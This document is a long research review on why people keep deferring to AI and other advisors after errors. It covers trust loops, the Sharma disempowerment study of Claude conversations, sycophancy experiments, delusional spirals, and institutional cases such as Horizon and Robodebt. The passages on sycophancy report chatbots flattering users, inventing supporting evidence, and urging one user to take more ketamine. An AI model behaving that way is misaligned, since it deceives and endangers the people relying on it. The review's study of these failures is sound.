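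People also hold visible errors against human experts. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an advisor's mistakes lowered people's trust in the advisor and their willingness to return for more advice. Whether or how an AI assistant stepped in made no significant difference. A second system that catches errors may therefore protect the person being advised but not the advisor's reputation.

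### How the three predictions fare

The experiments best support the prediction that visible errors lower trust, provided that someone other than the advisor points them out. Feedback cut the share of people who followed an always-wrong chatbot by more than half in Experiment 3, and it helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject bad answers. But the reaction is often too weak: 61% of participants followed a chatbot they had just seen fail four times. The main evidence that people can react too strongly is algorithm aversion, which was found with statistical models that could not respond to users' objections.

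The experiments barely test the prediction that people will reinterpret an error to protect the advisor. No participant had staked a job or a friendship on the advisor, so by Festinger's conditions they should have felt little need to defend it. Researchers also rarely asked participants to explain the errors. Jones and colleagues did, and participants whose chatbot was always wrong thought it was about as likely to have been mistaken as to have been told to mislead them. The second explanation was correct, but neither excuses the chatbot in the way a user who loves the model might, by saying that she had asked the question badly.

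The prediction that habit dulls people's attention is harder to assess, because most of the misplaced reliance in these experiments came from people who never learned of the errors. The unchanged estimates in Biswas and colleagues' data fit the prediction better, since those people saw every error. So do the wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants kept accepting despite feedback and payment. But nobody forms much of a habit in thirty questions, so only records of use over months can test the prediction.

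### What strangers in a laboratory can't show about communities

Survivorship bias is much less of a problem in these experiments than in studies of believers who stayed after a failed prophecy, because researchers choose the participants before the advisor errs and randomly decide who sees which errors. But the participants resemble scattered users and hardly anyone else, because they sit alone, have no history with the advisor and will never have to explain to a friend why they trusted it.

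The experimenter also decides what counts as an error, so participants who are told that an answer was wrong have nothing to argue about. On a forum devoted to one AI model, the members decide whether the model failed, the user gave it a bad prompt or the screenshot is a fake. Jensen's followers similarly discussed whether his date had been a prophecy or only a prediction. Outcome feedback might work less well in such a group, because members can reject it. It might also work better, because one member who checks an answer can warn thousands of others who would never have noticed the error.

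Laboratory studies also give participants no good way to leave an advisor. Jones and colleagues' participants had to talk to the same one five times. Outside the laboratory, a disappointed user can switch to another chatbot in a minute, while a caseworker may have to keep using the system her office has bought, whatever she thinks of it.

Researchers could recruit regular users of one model, show them all the same serious error, and randomly assign half to discuss it with other admirers of the model and half to think about it alone for the same length of time. Both groups would then ask the model for advice again. If Festinger and his colleagues were right that support from fellow believers helps people keep a belief after it is disproved, the users who discussed the error should defer more on the next question. Researchers could also use a record of the discussions to identify the excuses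 they made for the model.

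## How deference to AI can deepen over months of use

A person who consults an AI advisor every day may defer to it more after six months than she did at first, even if it hasn't improved. One proposed explanation is that good answers raise her trust, so she checks fewer of them. She then notices fewer errors, so she keeps trusting the advisor and checks even less.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot 100 questions about tax rules every month, and it always gets 10 of them wrong.

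| | Share of errors she notices | Errors she sees | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| June | 25% | 2 or 3 | 7 or 8 |
| December | 10% | 1 | 9 |

To her, the chatbot's error rate seems to have fallen from 5% to 1%. She would have seen the same drop if she had kept checking as carefully as in January and the true error rate had fallen from 10% to 2%. She can't tell from the mistakes she remembers whether the chatbot has improved or she has been checking less carefully. Meanwhile, the errors she passes on to clients have risen from 5 a month to 9.

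She can stop checking without being lazy. Suppose a check costs £2 of her time, and an error she misses costs a client £60. If she believes that 5% of answers are wrong, a check saves £3 on average, so it is worth making. If she believes that only 1% are wrong, it saves 60p, so she sensibly stops, even though at the true rate of 10% it would have saved £6.

The loop breaks if she learns of errors without checking for them, for instance when the tax office rejects a return. She could also protect herself by carefully checking 20 random answers a month, however much she trusts the chatbot. She would then find about two errors a month all year.

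### How strong the evidence is for each step

Some evidence suggests that using a chatbot raises trust in it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Only some of the chatbots had personal information about the user. In every group, people came to rate the chatbot as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. The changes were small, between 0.08 and 0.14 points a day on the rating scales. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions five days running. People may also have warmed to the chatbot because it was familiar, rather than because its advice had worked.

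Interviews and surveys suggest a similar pattern but can't show what causes it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a person who found an AI companion's advice useful and planned to return for more, and others who came to depend on a companion's advice after repeated support. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on chatbots said their use had "increased a lot", while others said theirs had increased a little.

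The least supported step in this account is the claim that trust reduces checking. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that none of the earlier work it reviews directly tested this claim in everyday chatbot use. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) comes fairly close. In its single-session experiment, people who thought the AI more competent were more likely to rely on it, even after the researchers controlled for their initial opinions. People who knew more about AI also relied on it more. But people who rely on an answer may have checked it first. People also check for reasons unrelated to trust, such as an employer's rules.

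People who check less miss more errors, almost by definition, except for errors that are obvious without checking. The last step, from hidden errors to continued trust, has good experimental support. When Jones and colleagues gave people no feedback, whether the chatbot had been right or wrong in earlier conversations made no detectable difference. None of these studies follows the same people through the whole loop, so we don't know how often people complete it or how long that takes.

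### Signs of deference in Claude conversations

In a study of ordinary Claude use, Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions go against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her opinion.

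The researchers could rarely see what users did after a conversation, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm. An AI model rated each of the 1.5 million conversations, all from one week in December 2025, as showing no potential or mild, moderate or severe potential. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is not very demanding on a scale with only four levels. A summary of the study by Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

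| Pattern in the conversation | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Could distort the user's beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Could replace the user's value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Could lead to actions against the user's values | 1 in 6,000 |
| User depends on the AI to get through daily life | 1 in 2,500 |
| User treats the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development, the most common subject.

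Users who treated Claude as an authority most often cast it as an expert or mentor, and less often as an owner, a divine being, or a parent or partner. The second-largest group in this category did the reverse and made Claude call them "Master". The software had flagged these users by mistake, so the true rate of users submitting to the AI is lower than the rate in the table. But signs that users had actually adopted a false belief or done something they regretted were more common when they treated the AI as an authority.

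Most of these users were asking what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, not resisting pressure, and they usually accepted the answer. In conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on, because the user built on each confirmation and asked for another. When users handed over moral judgements or actions, the degree to which they did so mostly stayed the same. So there is some evidence that deference deepens within a single conversation, but mainly where beliefs are concerned.

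Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues needed a different sample to look for change over a year. They used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People discussed risky subjects more often, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

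The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, so the releases alone can't explain it. Users may have become more comfortable sharing personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models could even have produced the rise by making fewer basic mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about simple failures. If the complaints fall to 150, the worrying share rises from 5% to almost 7%, although the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

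The users' ratings fit the idea that hidden errors sustain trust. Users generally liked potentially harmful conversations, but approval fell well below average when they had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements and showed signs of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs didn't know that anything had gone wrong, and they still gave above-average ratings.

### When the advisor adapts to its users

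Unlike the trust and checking loop, a second loop changes the advisor as well as the user. Users approve of answers that agree with them, the developer trains the next model to win approval, and that model agrees with users more. Users may then trust it more because it often confirms what they already think.

OpenAI set off something like this on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, it explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company's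 standard tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version.

The company made a mistake much like the bookkeeper's, relying on a measure that couldn't reveal the problem. The quick withdrawal shows that people can stop the loop, but the change was abrupt enough for users to notice and ridicule. Fewer people would notice if a model became slightly more agreeable every month for a year.

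Developers don't have to reward approval so directly. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to lead Claude to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. The replies the preference model scored highest took over the user's judgement about as often as the average reply did. Training on these scores would therefore not make the problem much worse, but wouldn't fix it either. The result is approximate because the AI that graded the replies was inconsistent.

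Experiments confirm that people can trust an AI more when it flatters them, even though its advice is worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people who got sycophantic advice about a conflict became less willing to repair it. The sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Yet people rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that one sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two results are compatible, since someone can understand a friend's side of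 a quarrel and still not apologise. But together they make it less clear how sycophantic advice makes people less willing to repair a conflict.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's style may therefore have the same result as training it on their approval.

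### How flattery can mislead an ideal reasoner

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that flattery can fool even careful people. One case that prompted their work was that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

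In the model, a user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. She starts at 50–50 and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, choosing each side as often as her current confidence implies. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
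3. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Every reply that supports one side multiplies the user's odds for that side by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), so she reaches 99% confidence once one side has 12 more supporting replies than the other. Early luck matters a great deal with a sycophantic chatbot, because if the first few replies happen to favour the false side, she states that opinion more often and gets more support for it.

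Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a false claim. The chatbot never aimed to convince the user of anything in particular. Users hardly ever became that sure with an impartial chatbot. They did so significantly more often when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of conversations when every reply was.

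They then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from inventing evidence, so that it could only choose which true fact to report. This helped, but not completely, because with two facts to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one points the wrong way, and the chatbot can usually find a true fact to support a false opinion. The second was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how often. This also helped, and very sycophantic chatbots became less dangerous than moderately sycophantic ones because she could easily recognise them. But the moderate ones still misled her more often than an impartial chatbot would have. Warned users were misled more often by selected truths than by inventions, probably because selection is harder to detect.

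The unwarned user is "ideal" only in that she calculates perfectly. She starts from a false belief that the chatbot is impartial, so it isn't surprising that she goes wrong. The warned user is a better test of the title's claim, and for her the extra risk was sometimes small. Neither user can ask anyone else, whereas a real user has friends, search engines and pharmacists, and one reliable outside source could correct her. The model therefore best describes someone who has stopped consulting other sources, which is how some of the worst cases developed.

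### How drift could spread through a group

The lock-in hypothesis extends the second loop to a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as a state in which some belief becomes dominant and lasting while the alternatives fade. Suppose many gardeners tell a chatbot that coffee grounds keep slugs off lettuce. The developer trains a new version on their conversations, and it repeats the claim. The gardeners take this as independent confirmation, although it partly comes from what they said themselves, and they repeat the claim more confidently to the next version.

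In one mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number, and each user keeps collecting unbiased but imprecise evidence. The AI gives each user's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group is certain to reach the truth eventually if (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is 1 or less, but has no chance of settling on it if the product is greater than 1. With 100 users, the group fails even if both weights are only slightly above 0.1.

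With a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough, but two things make this less alarming. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The AI in the model also learns only from its users, whereas real AIs learn from books and from tasks with answers that a computer can check. In a simulation, 100 copies of a small language model debated topics such as population decline while consulting an "expert" that only combined their own views. The copies converged on extreme positions, but the researchers had told them how much to trust the expert, and people may not behave like language models.

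Qiu and colleagues also looked for lock-in among real users. They analysed WildChat, a public record of a year of conversations between 167,062 people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A stricter test followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other changes. All six measures of variety fell after a new version arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

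Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety dropped. The measure also covers only what people type, which can become less varied without their beliefs changing. For example, variety would fall if students who once argued with a chatbot about religion, tax and vegetarianism started using it mainly for essays on one assigned topic.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines severe cases, using 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. An AI model labelled the messages, and agreed with human readers on 78% of a sample. It labelled over 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, and more than a third as telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance. After either the user or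 the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic.

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who had been through such spirals. Many said they began with practical tasks and later turned to the chatbot for emotional support or worked with it on grand theories. Its constant approval sometimes made it an "intellectual authority" to them. This is the clearest description of deepening deference, but it comes from people looking back on a disaster. Moore and colleagues interviewed many of their own participants for a parallel study, so the two groups probably overlap and shouldn't count as independent evidence. Both studies chose people because something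 had gone badly wrong, so they can't show how many others started the same way and came to no harm.

In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) argue that such cases are extreme versions of milder changes in the wider population. They distinguish a change in a particular belief from "epistemic drift", a slower change in how a person forms beliefs. They offer no new data, but their prediction differs from the lock-in hypothesis in that they think AI could split communities into countless bubbles of one person and one chatbot, each with its own standards of truth. Both could happen at once, since users of one model might come to agree about coffee grounds while each becomes convinced of a different theory of the universe.

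### Trials with small or mixed effects

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the effects of deference grow with use in a trial with 1,364 American adults. For three weeks, most of them had four conversations a week with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters, often something unwise they had done or were considering. The rest used no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

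But this shift appeared early and then persisted, whereas a loop would have made it grow. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also more willing to act on its advice, but that willingness did not increase over time. They felt more and more understood, yet they did not become more certain of their opinions or less humble about them. Three weeks may be too short to see such changes, and unlike many commercial chatbots, these did not remember earlier conversations. The results conflict with Akbulut and colleagues' finding that willingness to take advice rose slightly each day. Together, the studies suggest that deference can increase quickly at first, but nobody has shown that it keeps growing for months.

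Personalised chatbots did not consistently deepen deference in Akbulut and colleagues' trial. After the first day, people whose chatbot had been told to personalise its advice were less willing to take it than people with an ordinary chatbot. At the end, all the participants judged AI suggestions for new uses of a household object. Some suggestions were impossible, and personalisation did not make people accept more of them. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice from an AI that justified it badly.

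Some users grow more sceptical when they notice flattery. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people took a sycophantic chatbot less seriously, as they would a human yes-man, while others accepted or even welcomed the flattery. But Torres's delusion continued even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

Most people also seem to stay in charge of their work with AI. Anthropic (2026) let researchers at Stanford University study Claude conversations from April and May of that year, but not read any individual conversation. The user set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations, and users usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of copying it. But in over half, users handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. Users can also adapt an answer without checking it. The bookkeeper, for example, can rewrite a paragraph in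 her own style and leave the wrong tax rate in it. The data cover only two months, so they can't show whether people were more in charge a year earlier.

### Individual cases and a community's norms

Most of this evidence concerns individuals, but a user community's norms can change even if no single member is badly affected. Forum members might gradually stop asking each other for sources when someone posts an AI answer, even if none of them is deluded or calls the model "Master". Each may think the others have checked. A study that rated their private conversations individually would miss this change.

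A severe individual case may leave the group's norms unchanged or even strengthen them. If a member announces that he has learned the secret of faster-than-light travel from the model, the others may worry about him and become more careful themselves. Or they may join in, as the followers of Spiralism did.

After five days, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' trial found it more acceptable for people in general to ask chatbots for advice, and especially to share intimate information with them. This suggests that personal experience can change what people think is normal. But the participants were strangers who never discussed the question with each other, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have kept their new opinions after arguing with sceptical friends.

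## Why institutions keep or drop an advisor that has erred

Staff working under what Weber called legal authority can keep following an advisor that none of them believe in, because procedures, contracts and liability rules require it. Liability may be the strongest of these pressures. Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI system is wrong to refuse a claim. If she follows it and it is wrong, she has followed the procedure, and the claimant has to appeal. If she overrides it, there is a 30% chance that she is wrong, and her signed justification is in the file. Following the system is safer for her, though not for the claimant. If all her colleagues reason the same way, the office will record almost no overrides, and a manager may take this as evidence that the system works.

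### Escalation of commitment and normalisation of deviance

Organisations can also persist with something that is failing through escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they are responsible for having chosen it. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played a company's financial officer. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the rest were told that a predecessor had chosen. All the students then learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the division chosen earlier around $9 million.

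Students who inherited the bad choice gave the struggling division less money than those who had made it, so a belief that the division needed the money doesn't explain the difference. Staw, drawing on dissonance theory, argued that people want to justify themselves. They may also want to avoid looking incompetent to whoever judges them.

Staw and two colleagues later looked for escalation in 132 Californian banks over nine years. Banks admitted to more bad loans, and wrote more of them off, after senior managers left. This fits escalation, but new managers also have a selfish reason to declare losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors.

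Normalisation of deviance is the process by which people get used to a fault until they no longer see it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had escaped. Engineers had first found a damaged ring after the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981. They studied it and judged the risk acceptable, and flights continued. As more shuttles came back safely with damaged rings, the engineers accepted more damage. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the rings might fail in the cold. They couldn't prove it, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan concluded from documents and interviews that the managers had broken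 no rules.

The board that investigated the 2003 loss of another shuttle, Columbia, found a similar history of tolerated damage from falling foam. But both cases became known because they ended in disaster. Many engineers tolerate small faults for decades without an accident, and a researcher who starts from accidents will never find those cases.

Normalisation of deviance is a kind of drift in which people stop seeing a fault as a problem. Managers who are escalating their commitment to a project, by contrast, know that it is in trouble and defend it anyway.

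### Horizon

The two best-documented cases of an organisation relying on a faulty system are the British Post Office's Horizon, which was accounting software, and Australia's Robodebt, which applied a rule simple enough to work out on paper. Neither used AI, but both help predict what organisations do, because they stayed in use mostly for reasons outside the software.

Fujitsu and a company it owned supplied Horizon, the accounting software that the Post Office began installing in branches in about September 1999. The Post Office held the postmasters who ran branches contractually liable for missing money, so they often had to make good losses that Horizon showed but that had not happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that the software could show false losses. Postmasters started complaining almost as soon as they had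 it. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew or should have known about the problem, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

Between 2000 and autumn 2013, the Post Office prosecuted people in England and Wales using Horizon's figures, and public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland did the same. Williams estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people. The Post Office suspended thousands more postmasters, and by mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. The families of 13 people who killed themselves blame the false shortfalls in Horizon's accounts.

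The Post Office's handling of each error helped to hide the next one. A postmaster who paid £500 to cover a false shortfall made the books balance, so the accounts showed a repaid debt instead of a software fault. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants to plead guilty to false accounting rather than risk a theft conviction, which would probably have meant prison. Each guilty plea then seemed to confirm that Horizon had identified a criminal, much as the Azande took the witches identified by their poison oracle as confirmation that the oracle worked.

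English law made the figures harder to challenge. Under a 1984 act, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended scrapping this rule as burdensome, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Computer Weekly discovered that in 1995 the Post Office had written in support of the change. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone shows that it may not have been. If someone does, the side relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

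The Law Commission had foreseen that a defendant might know nothing about how the machine worked, and expected courts to ask for very little evidence of a fault. The Bentham's Gaze briefing *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* explains that defendants could not meet even this low standard, because they could not see Horizon's bugs from behind a counter and did not know which documents to ask for. The briefing proposes that whoever relies on disputed computer evidence should first have to disclose the system's known errors and audits. The government asked for views on reform in early 2025 and suggested that any new rule should also cover evidence generated by AI. *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* (Thimbleby, 2025) still treats the presumption as current law.

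Reliance on Horizon ended in stages. In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence in court without mentioning bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped prosecuting postmasters that autumn but kept insisting that Horizon was sound. Postmasters had formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 of them later sued. In 2019 the High Court found for them. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports that the court found Horizon had been "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010. Computer Weekly reports that the judge accused the Post Office of "institutional obstinacy" and compared its position to insisting that the Earth is flat. An internal *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) conceded that the Post Office had lost "on virtually every point".

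Most of the convictions stood for another four years. According to Southern Riverina News, it took public anger over a television drama in 2024 to produce a law that cleared those convicted. Lloyd (2026) reports in *Post Office scandal* that by October 2026 the authorities had settled about 87% of compensation claims and the bill had passed £1.7 billion. At the start of December, police were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

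Branches still use Horizon, but this doesn't depend on anyone at the Post Office believing in it. The Post Office no longer prosecutes people on Horizon's figures, but it had no replacement ready, so it extended its 1999 contract with Fujitsu to March 2027. It put the cost of the extra year at £41 million before tax, and said in its official notice that it may need another 6 to 12 months. It has now signed contracts for a new system, which it plans to introduce in phases.

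Escalation of commitment partly explains why the Post Office kept defending Horizon. After the first convictions, admitting that Horizon made mistakes would have meant admitting that innocent people had gone to prison. Staw's results suggest that a new boss who didn't make the original choice should find it easier to abandon, but the Post Office changed chief executives several times and kept the same position. This is probably because the legal liability belonged to the organisation, so each new chief executive inherited it, and it grew with every conviction. Normalisation of deviance may fit Fujitsu's engineers better, since they dealt with one bug after another for years while the system kept running.

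### Robodebt

Australia pays many welfare benefits fortnightly, based on what a person earned in that fortnight. Robodebt checked for overpayments by taking a person's annual income from the tax office and spreading it evenly over the year.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then studied for 13 fortnights, during which she drew a benefit and truthfully reported earning nothing. The calculation spread her A$26,000 evenly over the year, so it treated her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight that she was studying, and the government billed her for benefits she had been entitled to. The same calculation gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage. An expert who wrote a report on the scheme pointed out in The Conversation that averaging is especially unsuited to students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A person who disputed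 a bill had to find payslips that could date back to 2010.

Officials had a warning before the scheme began. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that in November 2014 the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Department of Human Services, which designed the scheme, apparently did not see this advice at the time, but it told its minister in a January 2015 briefing that the law might need to change. Ministers then approved a proposal for the 2015 budget which said no new law was necessary.

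The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and, according to Mortgage Business, raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that 381,000 of them paid more than A$750 million they did not owe.

Many people reported the errors. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by a financial regulator, notes that the scheme was already being heavily criticized in public by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that a tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal to a higher level, where decisions would have been published. The government could therefore keep losing cases without changing the policy, and the next person to receive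 a bill could not find out about the earlier rulings.

The scheme ended after Victoria's legal aid service took test cases to the Federal Court. The government cancelled the first woman's debt, which left the court with little to decide, but a second case went ahead. In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and days later it conceded in court that the second woman's debt was unlawful. In 2020 it agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts.

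Robodebt is a doubtful example of misplaced trust. Ministers wanted the money its calculation produced, so they had a reason to keep it whether or not they believed it was accurate. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the preface to the commission's July 2023 report. In it, Commissioner Catherine Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the legal problem from coming to light, criticised the ombudsman's office as an ineffective check, and wrote that public servants went to great lengths to help ministers find savings.

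### Organisations that withdrew

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. IBM developed it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and trained it largely on invented patients instead of real records. In 2017 the health news site STAT reported that a Danish hospital had dropped it after local doctors agreed with only about a third of its recommendations. A year later STAT described internal IBM documents that listed unsafe advice, including giving a drug that can cause bleeding to an invented patient who was already bleeding badly.

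The Danish doctors' disagreement with Watson doesn't prove that it was wrong, because they may have followed guidelines that differ from American ones. At a hospital in Bangalore, doctors agreed with Watson on 93% of breast cancer cases. But because its doctors still made every decision themselves, the Danish hospital could compare Watson's advice with their decisions and stop using it without hiring anyone. Hospitals sometimes withdraw even after a large investment. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, spent more than $62 million on a separate Watson project and let it lapse in 2016.

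The American property company Zillow began buying houses in 2018 to resell at a profit, using an algorithm to estimate their resale prices. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It then wrote $304 million off the value of the houses it still held, announced in November that it would close the business, and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive said that prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected. Managers probably also contributed to the losses, since the Wall Street Journal reported that they had deliberately raised offers in order to buy more houses.

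Every time Zillow sold a house, it found out how accurate its estimate had been, and it lost its own money on its mistakes. It still publishes automatic estimates of house values on its website. If one of these estimates is too high, a buyer who relies on it bears the loss.

### Why scandals are a biased sample

Scandals make organisations look more stubborn than they are. People know so much about Horizon and Robodebt because both went on long enough to ruin lives, and public inquiries then forced the release of internal documents. A council that tries a system for six months, finds it useless and lets the licence expire will not face one.

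Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab tried to correct this in *Automating Public Services* (2022), which found 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. The reasons included poor results, public criticism and lawsuits. But they could find only cancellations that somebody had written about, and they had no count of the systems still running, so their study can't show how often a failing system stays in use.

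Studying scandals also misses failures that no one has exposed. Before Horizon, some British postmasters used software called Capture. The government commissioned a report on Capture in 2024 and announced a further investigation into pre-Horizon software in October 2026. Both came long after people had stopped using the software, and after they had learned from the Horizon scandal what to look for.

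The bias also makes it hard to identify causes. In both scandals, people who spotted errors had no power to stop them. The same may be true of organisations that withdrew quickly, but nobody has systematically compared the two groups.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers' use of AI provides a direct test, because a language model can invent a court case and anyone can look it up. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had given him was real, and it answered that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. In an English case in 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had not checked it. In October 2025, two American federal judges admitted that members of their staff had used AI to draft faulty orders.

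Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had passed 500 decisions by late 2025 and was growing by several a day. At only two a day, it would reach about 1,200 by the end of 2026. Many of the people who relied on such material had no lawyer.

These numbers show that well-publicised punishments have not stopped the problem. Most people who read about a fined lawyer have never had a chatbot invent a case for them, and may assume they would notice if one did. Lawyers aren't necessarily getting more careless, though. If twice as many people use AI for legal research, the count could double even if each of them checks as carefully as before. The count also includes only those who got caught.

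Courts and law firms have mostly kept AI and added rules about checking it. They can do this because looking up a citation takes a minute and the other side in a case has every reason to do it. No opponent checks a letter of advice that stays with the client, so invented cases in it could go unnoticed for years.

### The Minab school strike

A recent dispute over an institution's reliance on AI concerns the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November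 26.

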